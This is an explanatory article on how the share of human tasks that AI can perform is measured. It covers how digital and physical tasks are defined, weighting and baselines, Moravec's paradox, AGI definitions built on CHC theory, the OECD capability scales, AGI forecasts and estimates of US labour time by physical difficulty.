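# Measuring how much of human competence AI covers in physical and in digital tasks

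## What counts as a physical task, and how coverage is calculated

One common way to judge artificial intelligence (AI) is to list tasks that people do, test machines on them, and report the share that the machines do well enough. Economists use these figures to guess which jobs will change, and AI researchers use them in arguments over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a machine about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.

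The task lists used to compare AI with humans differ. Most of the well-known ones contain only work that a person could do at a computer. Robotics laboratories test robots separately, using different methods, and compare them with different people. So "AI matches humans at most tasks" can be true on one list and false on another, even when the machines and test results are the same.

### Digital, physical and mixed tasks

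A digital task is one whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer, such as drafting a legal brief. Advising a customer by phone is also digital, since a computer can carry sound as well as text. A physical task requires sensing, moving through or handling things in the material world. The distinction doesn't depend on how much thought a task takes. Sorting recycling by hand takes little thought, but it counts as physical because the worker has to handle objects.

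Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, draw almost the same line. They ask whether someone could do the task entirely on a computer, then grade the remaining tasks by physical difficulty. They apply this question to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, where many entries mix digital and physical work. For example, they class the diagnosis in "diagnose and repair heating systems" as difficult reasoning that is purely digital, and the repair as simple reasoning plus handiwork in unpredictable surroundings, so a single label would be wrong for half of the entry. They therefore pair each task with the smaller work activities that O*NET links to it, which turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units.

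The line between physical and digital tasks is not always clear. Diagnosing a boiler is digital once the temperatures and error codes are on a screen, but part of the diagnosis is physical if somebody first has to take the casing off and listen to the pump.

Gao and Huang (2026) use much smaller units. With language models and a panel of 31 experts, they break 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 "micro-actions". On their automation index, which runs from 0 to 1, physical actions with tools average 0.054 and planning and design average 0.499. These are estimates of how far machines could take over the work, and no machine attempted any of it. Still, if they are roughly right, a middling score for a whole occupation may not match the score of any of its parts.

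In robotics, manipulation means handling objects, such as by grasping, turning, pouring or using a tool. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) lists it separately from locomotion, which is movement over ground or through air or water, and from navigation, which is working out where the robot is and planning a route. A driverless car, for example, navigates but does not manipulate objects.

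A robot policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, so a robot that can fold only the towels it practised on has not shown transfer. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, which helps to distinguish a bad policy from an impossible task. In *RoboWits* (2026), a collection of robot puzzles, people teleoperating in simulation solved all 60 of the tasks they tried, so the robot's body does not explain a policy's failure on those tasks. Some laboratories also use teleoperators as the human baseline.

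### The formula and the four choices inside it

Coverage is the weighted share of a stated set of tasks that AI performs at or above a stated standard:

coverage = (sum of the weights of the tasks passed) ÷ (sum of the weights of all tasks in the set)

Coverage is C = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of task i, and pᵢ is 1 if the AI passes that task and 0 if it fails. The hard part is choosing the task set, the weights, the pass standard and the human baseline before doing this calculation.

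The task set is the denominator of a coverage figure, and readers easily lose sight of it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge AI output on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. According to Sartor and colleagues' summary, models could complete about half of these tasks at average human quality or better. This figure is a share of text-based tasks, and the study did not measure the share of all work.

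Weights determine how much each task counts. An assessor can weight all tasks equally or weight them by hours worked, wages or the number of people employed. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, gives double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as core to the occupation.

The pass standard sets how well AI must perform a task for the task to count as covered. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask what it would take for AI to cut a worker's time on a task by at least 50%. The worker may still be doing the other half, so an AI can meet this standard even if it could never finish the task alone.

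The human baseline is the human performance that AI is compared with, which may come from a novice, an average worker or the best person alive. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. Carlsen is superb by human standards, but much weaker than ordinary chess software. A machine could therefore be at "human level" in chess across a very wide range of playing strength, depending on the baseline.

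Assessments often omit some of the information needed to calculate coverage. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that they specified neither the tasks to test nor a way to establish the human skill level for comparison. Coverage can't be calculated from the scale without both.

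Economists' "exposure" indices, which rate how much a technology could affect each occupation, use the same kind of weighted average, but with a graded score instead of pass or fail. Their results depend heavily on what the score measures. Schaal puts construction among the least exposed groups of jobs, while Sartor and colleagues rank pile-driver operators as the most exposed of 774 occupations. These results are compatible because Schaal had language models rate how readily AI should in principle be able to do tasks, whereas Sartor and colleagues had them rate how closely the abilities a job uses relate to the things robots are meant to do, whether or not any robot can do them yet. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound.

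### A toy example

Suppose an AI system is tested on six digital and four physical tasks of equal weight, with a robot attached where a task needs one. It passes five of the digital tasks and one of the physical ones. Its coverage can correctly be reported as 83% (5/6) if only digital tasks count, 25% (1/4) if only physical tasks count, or 60% (6/10) if all ten count.

Now suppose a pass first meant finishing the task in at least half of all attempts, and the assessor raises the threshold to nineteen attempts in twenty. Two of the digital passes and the only physical pass no longer count. Coverage falls to 50% of the digital tasks, none of the physical ones and 30% of the whole set, though the machine's ability hasn't changed. Switching the human baseline from an average worker to an expert could also lower coverage in this way.

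| Version of the example | Digital tasks only | Physical tasks only | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, lenient standard | 5/6 = 83% | 1/4 = 25% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Equal weights, strict standard | 3/6 = 50% | 0/4 = 0% | 3/10 = 30% |
| Lenient standard, physical tasks weighted double | 5/6 = 83% | 2/8 = 25% | 7/14 = 50% |
| Lenient standard, one failed physical task split in half | 5.5/6.5 = 85% | 1/3.5 = 29% | 6.5/10 = 65% |

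The last row is the heating engineer again, assuming that "diagnose and repair" was one of the three physical tasks the system failed. If that task is split into two tasks of half the weight each, and the system passes the diagnosis but fails the repair, all three figures go up even though the system's abilities haven't changed.

Coverage of the whole set also equals the digital coverage times the digital share of the weight, plus the physical coverage times the physical share. In the first row, that is 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 25% = 60%. Progress on digital tasks alone can therefore raise total coverage only up to a limit, which in this row is 70%, reached when a system passes all six digital tasks.

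### Moravec's paradox

The made-up scores are higher for the digital tasks because AI has historically mostly done better at them. The best-known statement of this pattern, called Moravec's paradox, is in the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to bring a computer to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

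Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen. Surprisingly, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. The only robots that could find and move the actual pieces were complicated and unreliable.

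Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of human ancestors depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it without noticing because until recently they had no competition. Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a human at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. Such estimates rest on a comparison between the retina and computer-vision programs, scaled up to the whole brain, which Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, concedes is "a risky extrapolation".

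A skill's evolutionary age cannot fully explain how hard it is for AI to reproduce. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange data far faster than people talk. He suggests, speculatively, that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and if being better at it also strongly improved survival or reproduction. Selection of that kind leaves people nearly equal in the skill. Walking and grasping look easy because almost everyone does them well, whereas mathematics looks hard because people differ enormously in it. Erdil's account predicts that the wider the gap between the typical person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should take the task over. He accordingly expected research mathematics and software engineering to go early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to go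 late. A commenter objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than everyone else. Another answered that gymnastics, unlike walking or running, is hardly an ancient skill. That seems fair, but it leaves some freedom to decide afterwards which skills count as ancient.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) described a "landscape of human competence" in which height stands for how hard a task is for computers. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. The water had reached the foothills by the late 1990s, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

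Height in Moravec's landscape shows how hard each human ability is for computers, but coverage is the share of the land under water. Calculating that share requires deciding how wide each hill is, which Moravec did not do. The peaks also don't match the physical tasks, since social interaction is one of them and much of it can take place through a computer. Mertens and colleagues use the water metaphor to ask whether AI abilities surge over a few tasks at a time, like crashing waves, or rise across many at once, like a tide. They find little evidence of waves, but they tested only text-based tasks, so their finding covers only part of the landscape.

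### Did researchers pick the examples?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that Moravec's paradox is largely an effect of selection. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it. A test would rate a sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Countless others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither group interesting. They talk about soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and about searching the web, which Narayanan considers hard for people and easy for machines. If the first two groups are left out, the remaining tasks will necessarily show a negative correlation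 between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, instead attributes the paradox to people remembering the cases that surprised them. It concludes that how hard a task is for humans has little or no correlation with how hard it is for computers. Erdil disagrees, arguing that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so the two should be correlated, but that the odd priorities of natural selection obscure the correlation.

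Some readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that Narayanan had attacked a claim nobody made. One wrote that the paradox was never meant to be exhaustive. Another said the real contrast is in the amount of information, because 32 bytes or less can record a chess position, while exabytes would not fully describe a flower, and a robot has to work in the physical world.

These replies support Moravec's original comparison, which was between two named groups of skills and was based on machines that people had built and tried. They don't support the popular version, that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI and the reverse, and the selection argument looks right against that version. The argument also counts against using the paradox to predict when AI will acquire a skill. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of a skill thought too ancient to copy, until deep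 learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Manipulation could improve in a similar way.

A fixed list of tasks, drawn up before anyone looks at the results, would remove the selection problem. Schaal comes closest to this, with more than 19,000 O*NET tasks, and finds that physical work is the least exposed. But the language models that rated the tasks had instructions based on the paradox and related theories, so the finding partly reflects the assumptions in those instructions.

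Selection has also affected definitions of AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions moved away from the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. In the toy example, this change in definition raises coverage from 60% to 83%.

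## Two lists of human abilities: one that leaves out the body and one that includes it

Definitions of AGI have narrowed roughly as Melanie Mitchell described, from anything a person can do to anything a person can do at a desk. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without excluding physical work. In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus asked when the first general AI system would arrive, and its conditions included a robot that could assemble a model car. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels that covered only non-physical tasks. A prominent 2025 definition covers "cognitive" abilities, and a 2026 forecasting question covers "primarily non-physical" occupations.

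The move away from physical abilities wasn't steady, and slow progress in robotics was probably not its only cause. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a review of how people test machines, already defined a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks. That definition excludes manual abilities, however good robots are. In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a list of abilities that included manual ones again.

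### Ten cognitive domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The human baseline is what such a person can often do, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people.

They use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to decide which abilities to test. CHC theory is a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one kind of number puzzle are usually good at another, psychologists infer a shared ability behind both. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the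 middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC theory, at least implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the theory and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. Each domain has smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The tests are adapted from ones psychologists give to people, and anyone can check by hand whether a model can do the tasks. Because there is no fixed dataset, it is harder for a model to score well by memorising a benchmark, but scores depend more on the assessor's judgement.

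| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information for a short time | 2% | 4% |
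| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gives scores for only these two models, and both are now far behind the best systems. The 57% is therefore out of date as a measure of AI at the end of 2026, but it still illustrates how much a total score depends on which abilities are on the list.

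### What a physical domain would do to the total

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they are interested in "the capabilities of the mind", not the quality of its sensors or the parts that move it. CHC theory includes both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six "physical or sensory" abilities in psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities that the AGI definition omits. By elimination, these must be smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, physical skill, speed of movement, and specialised knowledge. Specialised knowledge is hardly physical, so five would be a fairer count. McGrew also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, so the omission was surely deliberate.

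Suppose the definition had *k* extra physical domains, each with the same weight as the other ten. If T is the old total and s₁ to sₖ are the percentage scores on the new domains, then:

new total = (10 × T + s₁ + … + sₖ) ÷ (10 + k)

A language model with no robot attached scores zero on every physical domain. Adding one such domain would therefore lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 52% (570 ÷ 11), and adding three would lower it to 44% (570 ÷ 13).

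| Physical domains added | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | A model with full marks on the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% | 100% |
| One, score 0 | 25% | 52% | 91% |
| Three, score 0 | 21% | 44% | 77% |
| One, score 50% | 29% | 56% | 95% |
| Three, score 50% | 32% | 55% | 88% |

Adding a domain lowers a model's total only if the model scores lower on it than its existing average, so half marks would raise GPT-4's total and slightly lower GPT-5's. The last column matters more for arguments about AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score of 100% on their ten domains as AGI. Without a robot, a model with that score would get 77% if the list also included three physical domains, and 67% if it included all five of McGrew's.

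Equal weighting is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that psychologists developed CHC theory without AI in mind, but that the weights and adapted tests were chosen later for AI and need to be disclosed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also builds a generality score on CHC theory, but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. If GPT-5's 57% were used as the score for the reasoning half (a loose substitution, since the domains differ), a model without a body would score 28.5% overall.

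The plain average is open to question as well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that an extreme deficit in one mental faculty usually impairs a person badly, however good the others are. It therefore compares models under several ways of averaging, which differ in an exponent *p*. In a generalised mean of this kind, with the *n* domain scores x₁ to xₙ running from 0 to 1, the total is

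Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores lower the total more. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5's total is 49% on the ten domains, 41% if one physical domain is added with a score of zero, and 29% if three are. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-5's total would already be zero because of its memory storage score. So leaving out the body matters most to people who think general intelligence requires every part to work.

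### Is motor control part of the mind?

There is a decent case for leaving the body out. A person paralysed from the neck down is no less intelligent, and giving a robot a better gripper doesn't make it cleverer. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe their score as a measure of human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and don't offer it as a predictor of automation. Leaving the body out has a practical advantage too, though they don't base their case on it. Anyone can check a model's algebra, but two laboratories with different robots may get different results from the same software.

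*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* justifies the heavy weight it gives to sensorimotor abilities with evidence that embodiment is central to human cognition. On its own, this evidence isn't a strong reason to require a machine to have a body, because the machine might acquire the same abilities in another way.

A better objection is that motor control is not hardware. If a robot policy fails a *RoboWits* puzzle that people solved with the same simulated robot, it lacks the ability to decide how to move, which looks like a capability of the mind by the definition's own criterion. The paralysis example is also weaker than it seems, because a spinal injury cuts the connection between brain and muscles but can leave the control skill largely intact. Some people with such injuries have moved robot arms through brain implants.

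It is also hard to justify excluding touch because it needs sensors, since sight and hearing need them too. The definition sensibly tests those two senses by checking how a model interprets an image or a sound. One could test touch the same way, by giving a model the readings from a robot's fingertips and asking whether the object is about to slip. The definition even includes some movement. Its speed domain covers "pointer fluency", which is how quickly and accurately one moves something like a virtual mouse, and its auditory domain covers keeping time with a beat.

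Separating mind from hardware therefore justifies leaving out strength, reach and the quality of the motors, but not skilled control of whatever body is available. An assessor could test that skill fairly by comparing an AI control policy with a person operating the same robot.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's definition of manipulation fits this objection, because it includes the movements, the perception that guides them, and the thinking needed to plan and adjust them. Manipulation is one of nine AI Capability Indicators. The others are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; and robotic intelligence, which is the ability to combine perception, movement, language and judgement to carry out whole tasks independently. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists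 a tenth, consciousness, which is not among the nine published scales.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the list contains abilities instead of tasks because an economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for most readers to make sense of. A single task also usually draws on several abilities that AI may affect differently. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

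Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The rating is the highest level at which the best AI systems perform reliably. One chapter requires systems to meet "most aspects" of a level and another requires all of them, which affects the rating in close cases. The experts used the more lenient standard when they gave language models a 3 for language, even though the models made up facts and reasoned poorly at the time.

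For the two physical scales, the levels run as follows.

| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Handles varied shapes and some pliable materials amid low to moderate clutter; struggles with slippery or elastic things. Example: putting toy blocks in a container | Carries out predefined tasks in partly structured places with minimal human contact. Example: moving supplies around a hospital |
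| 3 | Copes with moderate clutter and with reflective or low-friction surfaces; rapid repositioning in the hand may still be hard. Example: setting a table | Carries out tasks of several steps, works with people and adapts to moderate change. Example: helping to assemble furniture |
| 4 | Finds and handles half-hidden objects, including soft ones and ones with moving parts, but less efficiently than a person. Example: unloading a dishwasher | Pursues long, complex goals under uncertainty and knows its limits. Example: cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
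| 5 | Equals a skilled person in any environment under strict time limits. Example: helping someone get dressed | Does many complex tasks in unstructured places, works out vague instructions and makes ethical decisions. Example: assisting a disabled person at home |

The robotic intelligence scale isn't purely physical, because the top of it requires ethical judgement and social skill as well as movement. The other seven scales aren't purely digital either. The social interaction scale counts having a body as one of its dimensions, and the experts gave ChatGPT's GPT-4o model a 2 partly because it has none. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got a 2, because it has a body and a basic identity but is much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

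OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the state of the art in November 2024. Language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory are at level 3. Social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, manipulation and robotic intelligence are at level 2.

Robot manipulation and problem solving are both rated at level 2, but the levels were not designed for comparing fields. The experts divided each scale so that the lower levels covered what AI had already achieved and the upper levels covered what remained. The OECD says this is why every rating came out as 2 or 3. Each level 2 describes a stage in the history of one field, and the remaining steps may not be equally long in both. The OECD publishes no overall score, but the average across all nine scales would be 2.4, and leaving out the two physical scales would raise it only to 2.6.

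Including the body changes the test for AGI much more. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Under that rule, an AI that can't dress a patient would fail, however good its language skills. Yet in the same chapter, the OECD says that people generally understand AGI as AI that matches the full range of human *cognitive and social* abilities, which leaves out the physical ones. It doesn't comment on the mismatch.

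The physical ratings are also based on less evidence than the language rating. OECD's review of language sampled about half of roughly 40 types of test task. The reviewer for manipulation found 11 benchmark tasks, none of which comprehensively covers level 4 or 5. For robotic intelligence, the experts relied on a literature review, workshops and interviews. Their example of a level 5 task is high-performance driving in diverse and changing environments. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in a few American cities when robotic intelligence as a whole received a 2, so a machine can do well at one demanding physical task without raising the rating for the whole field.

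All nine ratings are two years old. They predate the stronger reasoning models of 2025 and everything since, so the 2 for problem solving is badly out of date, and the physical ratings need checking against newer robots. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists a new measure of how AI may affect occupations, published in May 2026, but no newer ratings.

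### From abilities to occupations

For roughly 900 occupations, the new OECD AI Exposure Measure compares the level of ability required on each of the nine scales with AI's current level. The distance between the two is the AI Capability Gap Index. For example, if a job requires level 4 manipulation and robots are at level 2, they are two levels short on that scale. The OECD interprets a small gap as high potential exposure.

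Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the figures:

| Group of occupations | Total gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
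| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Two largely manual groups thus rank second and third in exposure, well ahead of lawyers and teachers. Moravec's paradox would suggest nearly the reverse, and the ranking is hard to reconcile with Schaal's index, in which physical work is the least exposed.

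This is partly because much factory work happens in controlled surroundings. The OECD notes that robots still far from human ability can affect jobs wherever objects and environments can be standardised. But Digital Watch reports larger gaps for jobs with non-standardised physical activity, and InvestmentNews lists firefighters among the most protected workers, along with judges, psychiatrists and chief executives.

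The rest probably comes from adding nine scales together. A kitchen or assembly job may demand little on the language, creativity and critical thinking scales, so AI has little or no gap on them. Suppose a robot falls two levels short on manipulation and meets every other requirement. If the index sums the shortfalls, the total is 2, the same as the average for production work. But if the job consists mostly of handling things, the robot may not be able to do any of it. For lawyers, modest shortfalls on many scales can add up to a much larger total, even though AI already drafts much of their text. Total gap and coverage can easily rank jobs differently, because the first measures how far AI is from a job's whole profile and the second measures how many of the job's tasks AI can do now.

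For manual jobs, the separate gaps are more useful than the total. The OECD treats exposure as having several dimensions, with some occupations more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. InvestmentNews compares a data entry keyer with a warehouse worker, who may both be highly exposed but to quite different machines. It also reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread into computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If the index still uses the November 2024 ratings, as the lack of newer ones suggests, some of that spread has probably happened already. The gap between AI's abilities and those needed for firefighting also depends on robots, so a one-level rise in cognitive ability wouldn't close it. The OECD presents these results as potential exposure, not a forecast of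 job losses.

### Forecasts with and without a robot

Forecasters face the same choice of list, because they have to define AGI before they can predict when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

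This question excludes occupations that are mainly physical, and then excludes the physical tasks from the occupations that remain. A laboratory manager's job stays on the list, for example, but without the occasional task of unjamming a centrifuge.

The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. Readers often miss that these dates are conditional. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which they would think AGI more likely than not falls between those years.

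Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes only one physical task. The system must be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people when connected to a suitable robot. It must also pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human, and score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems. A copy of the question page saved by the Longterm Wiki on March 15, 2026, shows an estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters.

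So the question that requires a robot has the *earlier* date, by about 18 years. It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasters expect robots before office software. The questions differ in almost everything else too:

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Physical requirement | None | Assemble one model car |
| Digital requirement | Nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A conversation test, an exam and programming problems |
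| Human baseline | 90th-percentile professional | Varies by test |
| Availability and cost | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Tested and publicly announced |
| Who answers | Recruited experts, superforecasters and the public | Anyone who joins the site |
| Estimate | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens by 2100 | September 2032 |
| Date of estimate | April to May 2026 | March 2026 |

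The breadth of the digital requirement probably explains much of the gap. An AI system would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test if it were weak at one task in one profession, whereas a laboratory could work specifically on passing the four Metaculus tests. Even the physical test among those four is narrow by the OECD's standards. Assembling a small model takes fine manipulation, but a robot could do it on a tidy bench with no people nearby, rather than in an unfamiliar kitchen.

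Neither date deserves much confidence. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for one model on May 8, before the survey closed. The Metaculus estimate has moved later, to 2032. In an earlier snapshot, with 1,499 forecasters, it was April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. Neither snapshot shows how much of the shift came from doubts about the robot. To find that out, Metaculus would have to ask the same people the same question with the model car removed.

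## Sorting all paid work in the United States by physical difficulty

A forecast about "primarily non-physical" occupations is more useful if the reader knows how much work is physical. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that purely digital work takes up slightly under half of all paid working time in the United States. They grade the work in 923 O*NET occupations on separate scales for how much thought it takes, what physical abilities it requires, and how far rules restrict the use of AI.

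### From tasks to hours

Each of the 23,850 units pairs one of O*NET's 18,796 tasks with a "detailed work activity", a short description that several occupations can share. A task yields one unit for each of its activities. For example, one task for chiropractors is to review patients' histories, examine the patients and interpret their x-rays. It yields three units, one each for gathering information from histories, examining patients and diagnosing conditions.

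The activity alone would be too vague to sort by physical difficulty. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study based on O*NET, gives the example of "execute sales or other financial transactions". A casino cashier does this in person with cash, while an online merchant does it entirely on a computer.

Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) grade every unit. Each model gets the same instructions of about 5,200 words and a profile of the occupation, and must write out its reasoning before giving a grade. If the three disagree, each gets the others' reasoning and grades the unit again, and the majority grade is used. This produces a majority on all three scales for 98.5% of units, and the whole process costs less than $100.

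Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate the hours spent on each unit by multiplying the number of people in each occupation by the share of their time that the unit takes. They estimate that share from O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is, not from timing workers.

### Five levels of physical difficulty

The physical scale runs from D0 to D4, and each level has a test that separates it from its neighbours.

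| Level | What the task requires | Boundary test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing physical | Can someone do it entirely on a computer? | Drafting a report |
| D1 | Sensing a place or moving through it | Can someone do it without touching particular objects? | Inspecting a site |
| D2 | Handling objects in controlled surroundings | Could engineers fully control the workspace? | Loading metal parts into a machine |
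| D3 | Handling objects in variable surroundings | Could the worker pause for five seconds without consequence? | Picking strawberries |
| D4 | Sensing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure | Would a five-second pause cause failure? | Some surgery |

The cognitive scale rates a task by whether someone could write a manual for it. At C0, the action is so obvious that a manual would be absurd, and at C1, a complete manual is possible. At C2, a manual can give guidelines, but the worker must use judgement. C3 tasks need a specialist, and C4 tasks produce knowledge that other people will put in their manuals.

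The regulatory scale runs from R0, where nothing restricts the use of AI, to R4, for acts that only a person can perform, such as giving sworn testimony. In the grades between, the restrictions come from customers' expectations (R1), professional standards (R2) or laws (R3). The grade depends on whether a rule stops a licensed professional from using AI as an aid, so a licensing law doesn't automatically give a task a high grade. For example, a nurse's record-keeping is R0, but giving patients controlled drugs is R3.

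The next table shows the share of all paid labour time at each combination of cognitive and physical level, whatever the rules say.

| | C0: self-evident | C1: procedural | C2: judgement in context | C3: expert synthesis | C4: discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 1.5% | 15.3% | 27.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 48.9% |
| D1 | 0.7% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| D2 | 2.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
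| D3 | 2.2% | 12.3% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| D4 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | 6.4% | 44.6% | 42.7% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 100% |

Work that involves handling things (D2 and above) takes up 36.3% of labour time. The paper's text gives 31.6% in one place, which must be a mistake, since the totals in its table add up to 36.3%.

The table gives the share of labour time in each category, which corresponds to the width of each hill in Moravec's landscape. Work at C2 or below, which Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider within the intellectual reach of current AI, makes up 93.7% of labour time. If intellectual difficulty were the only obstacle, AI could already help substantially with nearly everything people are paid to do. But more than half of that work, 49.0% of all labour time, also requires some contact with the physical world. Most of the work at D2 and D3 is procedural,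 so someone could write a complete manual for it, but a machine would still have to carry out the physical steps, such as picking a strawberry.

### The same work as 45% and as 91%

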